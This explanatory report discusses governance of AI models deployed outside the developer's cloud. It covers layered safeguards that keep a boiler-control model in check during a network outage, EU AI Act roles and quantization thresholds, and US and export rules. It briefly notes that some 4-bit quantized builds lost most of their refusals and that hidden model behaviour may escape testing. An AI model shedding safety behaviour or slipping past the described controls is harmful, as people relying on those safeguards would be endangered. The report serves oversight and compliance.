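| Close the valve, partly or fully | Allowed | Allowed for 24 hours |
| Open it by up to 5 percentage points a minute, to at most 60% | Allowed | Allowed for 24 hours |
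| Open it beyond 60% | If a remote engineer approves | Refused |
| Raise the pressure limit | If a remote engineer approves | Refused |
| Restart the boiler after an emergency stop | If people on site and a remote engineer approve | Refused; people on site restart it by hand |
| Load a new build or new rules | If the signature is valid | Refused |

No action becomes easier when the connection fails. Otherwise an attacker could gain something by cutting the cable.

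The engineers chose 60% because at that opening the pressure stays below 8 bar even when the factory uses very little steam. The model can therefore make poor decisions all Friday night without endangering anyone. If an intruder also edits the mediator's limit to 100%, the pressure climbs to 9 bar, where a mechanical switch cuts power to the valve's motor and the spring closes the valve. The switch senses the pressure directly, so false readings from the model's sensor don't affect it.

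The 24 hours run out on Saturday at 6 pm. By then the demand forecast is a day old, and the developer may have withdrawn the build without the site knowing. The mediator stops passing on the model's commands, and the simple controller takes over and holds the pressure at 6 bar. This wastes some gas, but the factory keeps running. During the second day, the model is only allowed to record what it would have done.

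During the outage, the developer, the cloud company and the remote engineers can't stop the model, but the mediator, the pressure switch and anyone on site using the emergency stop still can. If the factory is empty at weekends and the nearest engineer lives three hours away, the automatic protections have to keep the boiler safe by themselves for at least three hours. The engineer should leave for the site as soon as contact is lost, since nobody there will ring to report a problem.

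The machine logs one entry a second, so it has 172,800 entries by Sunday evening. At 200 bytes each, they total about 35 MB, which even a one-megabit-per-second connection can upload in under five minutes. The machine then checks whether the developer has withdrawn the build and installs any updates it missed, while an engineer compares the model's recorded recommendations with what the simple controller did. The model resumes control of the valve only when the engineer agrees.

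## Who is legally responsible for a model that runs in many places?

When a model runs outside the developer's cloud, several companies may have contributed to a wrong answer. Suppose the medicines assistant's developer, an American company, licenses the weights to a French company, which quantizes them to 4 bits. A German manufacturer builds the quantized model into a bedside device that recommends doses, an Austrian reseller sells the device, and a hospital in Vienna uses it. The EU's AI Act gives each of them different duties, based on what they did and whose name is on the product.

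### Who is who under the AI Act

The Act has separate rules for AI *systems*, such as the bedside device, and *general-purpose AI models*, such as the developer's weights. The *Article 24* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the legal definitions beside the text. A *provider* develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An *importer* is based in the EU and puts on the market a system that carries the name of someone based outside the EU. A *distributor* is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available in the EU. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except for private purposes.

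| Party | Role for the device | Role for the model |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | Supplier | Provider |
| French compression company | Supplier | Normally none |
| German manufacturer | Provider | None, but it relies on the developer's documentation |
| Austrian reseller | Distributor | None |
| Hospital in Vienna | Deployer | None |

There is no importer here because the manufacturer is German. If the manufacturer were in Boston and the reseller brought the device into the EU, the reseller would be the importer and would have to check that the manufacturer had completed the required safety assessment and written the technical documentation.

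The suppliers' main duty to the manufacturer is to sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the manufacturer needs to comply. The Act exempts people who publish free and open-source components, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which shows the law as amended in July 2026. A manufacturer that downloads a quantized version of such a model from a public hub would therefore need an agreement with an uploader it may know only by a username.

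A registry that delivers a model's weights is a distributor in the technical sense, but it may not be one in law. The legal duties concern making an AI system available, and weights alone may not count as an AI system.

### What the reseller has to check

Before selling a high-risk system, a distributor must check that it carries the CE mark (the maker's declaration that it meets EU requirements) and comes with the declaration of conformity and instructions. The distributor must also check that the provider has put its contact details on the product and has a quality management system. If the distributor has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must stop selling it until somebody fixes the problem. While the system is in its care, the distributor must ensure that storage and transport don't make it unsafe, which for software presumably means keeping the files intact.

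The reseller's duties continue after the sale. If a second hospital tells the reseller that the device has recommended ten times the right dose, the reseller must correct, withdraw or recall the devices it sold, or make sure the manufacturer does. If the fault endangers people, the reseller must also inform the manufacturer and the authorities immediately.

Under the Act, the reseller's responsibility depends on the information it has, and it does not have to test the model. This is reasonable for a company that also sells beds and monitors, but unless somebody tells the reseller, it will not know that a 4-bit build no longer refuses requests it should refuse.

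### How a reseller or hospital becomes the provider

A distributor, deployer or anyone else takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system in three situations:

- *It puts its own name on the system.* The reseller would become the provider by selling the device under its own brand, although a contract can divide the duties differently.
- *It makes a substantial modification.* This means a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects whether the system complies, or that changes its purpose. If the hospital replaced the device's build with a smaller one to free up memory, it could easily qualify.
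- *It gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.* A hospital that set up a general chatbot to decide doses could become the provider of a high-risk system without changing a single weight.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new one. The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), lists technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing as part of this help. It also allows fines for failing to cooperate. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many chatbot companies will probably add this restriction to their terms, and a hospital that ignores it will have the provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

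### When the high-risk duties start

Whether the device is high-risk depends on its use. Software that recommends doses will normally count as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which makes it high-risk under the Act's Annex I, the list of product laws. If the same model sorted emergency patients by urgency, it would be high-risk under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses.

The July amendment postponed both sets of duties, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms these dates. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit for products whose own laws protect people equally well, so the manufacturer cannot yet be sure which duties will apply. For a factory robot with the same model, most of the AI requirements would come from machinery law,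 because the amendment moved them there.

If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a device before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Even so, systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, and this deadline may apply to a public hospital's device.

The grace period discourages safety improvements that require a significant redesign. A manufacturer that switches to a different model to fix a dosing fault might have to put the whole device through the new assessment, which it would avoid by keeping the old model. Regulators could reduce this problem by explaining early which model updates count as significant.

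### Does quantizing a model create a new provider?

The American developer's duties as provider of a model already apply. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and put a copyright policy in place, and the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models have further duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the developer keeps its duties as model provider when another company builds the model into a system, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market.

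Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original (the European Commission's *General FAQ*). Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the threshold applies only to other companies. If the developer quantizes its own model, it is legally still the same model.

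A rough calculation shows how far quantization is from the threshold. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text. Suppose a model with 31 billion weights learned from 10 trillion tokens (an invented figure):

6 × (31 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

and a third of that is about 6.2 × 10²³. If the French company rounds the weights after training and runs a million tokens of sample text through the model to guide the rounding, it needs about two operations per weight per token, or 6.2 × 10¹⁶ in total. That is a ten-millionth of the threshold.

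Quantization-aware training with 200 billion tokens would take more compute, 3.7 × 10²² operations, but still only 2% of the original. A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it has to use a substitute threshold, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. For most general-purpose models this is a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²², so the French company would become a provider if it could not determine the original figure. For models with systemic risk, the substitute threshold is a hundred times higher.

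Under current guidance, ordinary quantization does not create a new model provider. This spares thousands of small companies and volunteers paperwork, but the computing power used for a modification is a poor measure of how much it affects safety. Some of the 4-bit builds that Kadadekar tested had lost most of their refusals, and producing them would have taken a tiny fraction of the training compute. The manufacturer, as provider of the device, must find such faults. If the same build runs in an ordinary phone app that is not high-risk, possibly nobody has a duty under the Act to test whether it still refuses.

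### Security updates for connected products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a device or network, including phones, apps and industrial controllers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also provide free security updates for at least five years, or for as long as the product is likely to be used if that is shorter. Each update must stay available for at least ten years or until the support period ends, whichever is later.

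The Cyber Resilience Act covers the nurses' phones and the factory's boiler controller, but not the bedside device, because medical devices have their own law. If a high-risk AI system falls under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, meeting the former's essential requirements can also satisfy the latter's cybersecurity requirements.

An update that corrects a wrong maximum dose counts as a security update only if an attacker could exploit the fault. The five-year duty therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep improving the model's answers.

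### What three US state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train the strongest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have to publish and follow a safety framework, which developers used to write voluntarily. The law counts making a model available to a third party as deploying it, so a frontier developer has to publish a report on a new model even if only a cloud partner will run it.

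Neither the partner nor the hospital has these duties for a model it did not train. The developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and these can include events on the partner's or hospital's machines. Theft of the weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so SB 53 would not require a report if someone copied a frontier model from a customer's building and nobody was hurt.

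The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes similar duties for large developers from 1 January 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Both laws place these duties on developers, but an audit could indirectly cover a partner if the developer's safety framework includes commitments about the partner's security. For that, the developer would need a contract giving the auditor access to the partner.

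None of these laws is likely to apply to the medicines assistant, because its model is far below the threshold. A 31-billion-weight model would have to be trained on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.

### Rules about location

The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, allows hospitals to send patient records outside the EU under certain conditions, for instance if the European Commission has found that the receiving country protects data adequately. National data residency rules can be stricter. France requires certified hosts of health data to store it in the European Economic Area. If an engineer in California reads the Viennese device's logs on a screen, that also counts as a transfer, even if the files never leave Austria. The manufacturer therefore has to plan its monitoring to comply with these rules.

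The United States' AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The government announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). General restrictions on dealing with sanctioned organisations and military users remain.

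The November rule instead controls the chips that run the models. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. It also adds a licence requirement for sending such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for recipients or users with an American parent company, if the exporter files reports.

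That exception could matter to Petrobras and Forlex, the Brazilian companies interested in running Claude in their own buildings. Amazon owns and operates the hardware in an AI Factory, so it may qualify. But the Brazilian customer uses the computing power, so lawyers will have to work out who counts as the user.

If Congress wanted to license weights again, it would also face a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

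### The proposal to bar Chinese models from federal work

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The recommendations are not yet binding.

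The main argument for a ban is that a model is hard to remove later. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to Chinese telephone equipment. Rural carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. Unlike equipment, which stays where it was installed, a model can pass through several companies under new names, and its behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. Mark Montgomery, a security expert quoted by Smalley, expects companies to ignore such risks when a product is cheaper.

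One argument against a ban comes from the chairs themselves, who find that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. A ban would therefore raise contractors' costs or leave some of them with worse models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in a CNBC story reposted on Slashdot, considers federal procurement bans possible but an outright ban on Chinese open models impossible. A Chinese model running on a contractor's own server doesn't send data to China unless the surrounding software does.

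The chairs also cite as evidence an attacker who broke into South Korean banks with a tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. American procurement rules would not have stopped that attacker, because anyone can download the model.

Hidden behaviour is a better argument for a ban, because nobody can yet rule it out by testing. That risk justifies caution in sensitive work. But a ban will work only if contractors can tell where their models came from. If the French company had quantized a Chinese model and renamed it, a German manufacturer selling to an American veterans' hospital might break the rule without knowing. The chairs also recommend a bill of materials for AI, which would help if every company in the supply chain filled it in truthfully.

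### Duties that need several parties

Many duties have one legal owner who cannot fulfil them without the others. The table returns to the bedside device under the AI Act.

| Duty | Who has it | What others have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the device is safe before sale | Manufacturer | Developer's known failures, French company's quantization settings |
| Monitor the device in use | Manufacturer | Hospital's logs and complaints |
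| Keep people in control of its use | Hospital | Manufacturer's instructions and a way to override the device |
| Withdraw a dangerous device | Manufacturer | Reseller's list of buyers, hospital staff who switch it off |

Suppose a nurse in Vienna notices a dangerous recommendation. The hospital has to stop using the device and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. The manufacturer can reproduce the answer only if the hospital kept the question and the build's hash. To find out whether the fault came from the original weights or from rounding them, the manufacturer has to compare the build with the developer's 16-bit version. If it contracted only with the French company, it may have no right to that version. The manufacturer should therefore secure access to that version before selling the first device.

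An injured patient should not have to wait for that investigation. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective devices even if they were not careless. A company that supplied a defective component, such as a badly quantized model, can be liable too. The patient can claim the full amount from any liable company and leave the companies to divide it among themselves. If the hospital had replaced the model with its own build, it could count as a manufacturer and face the claim itself.
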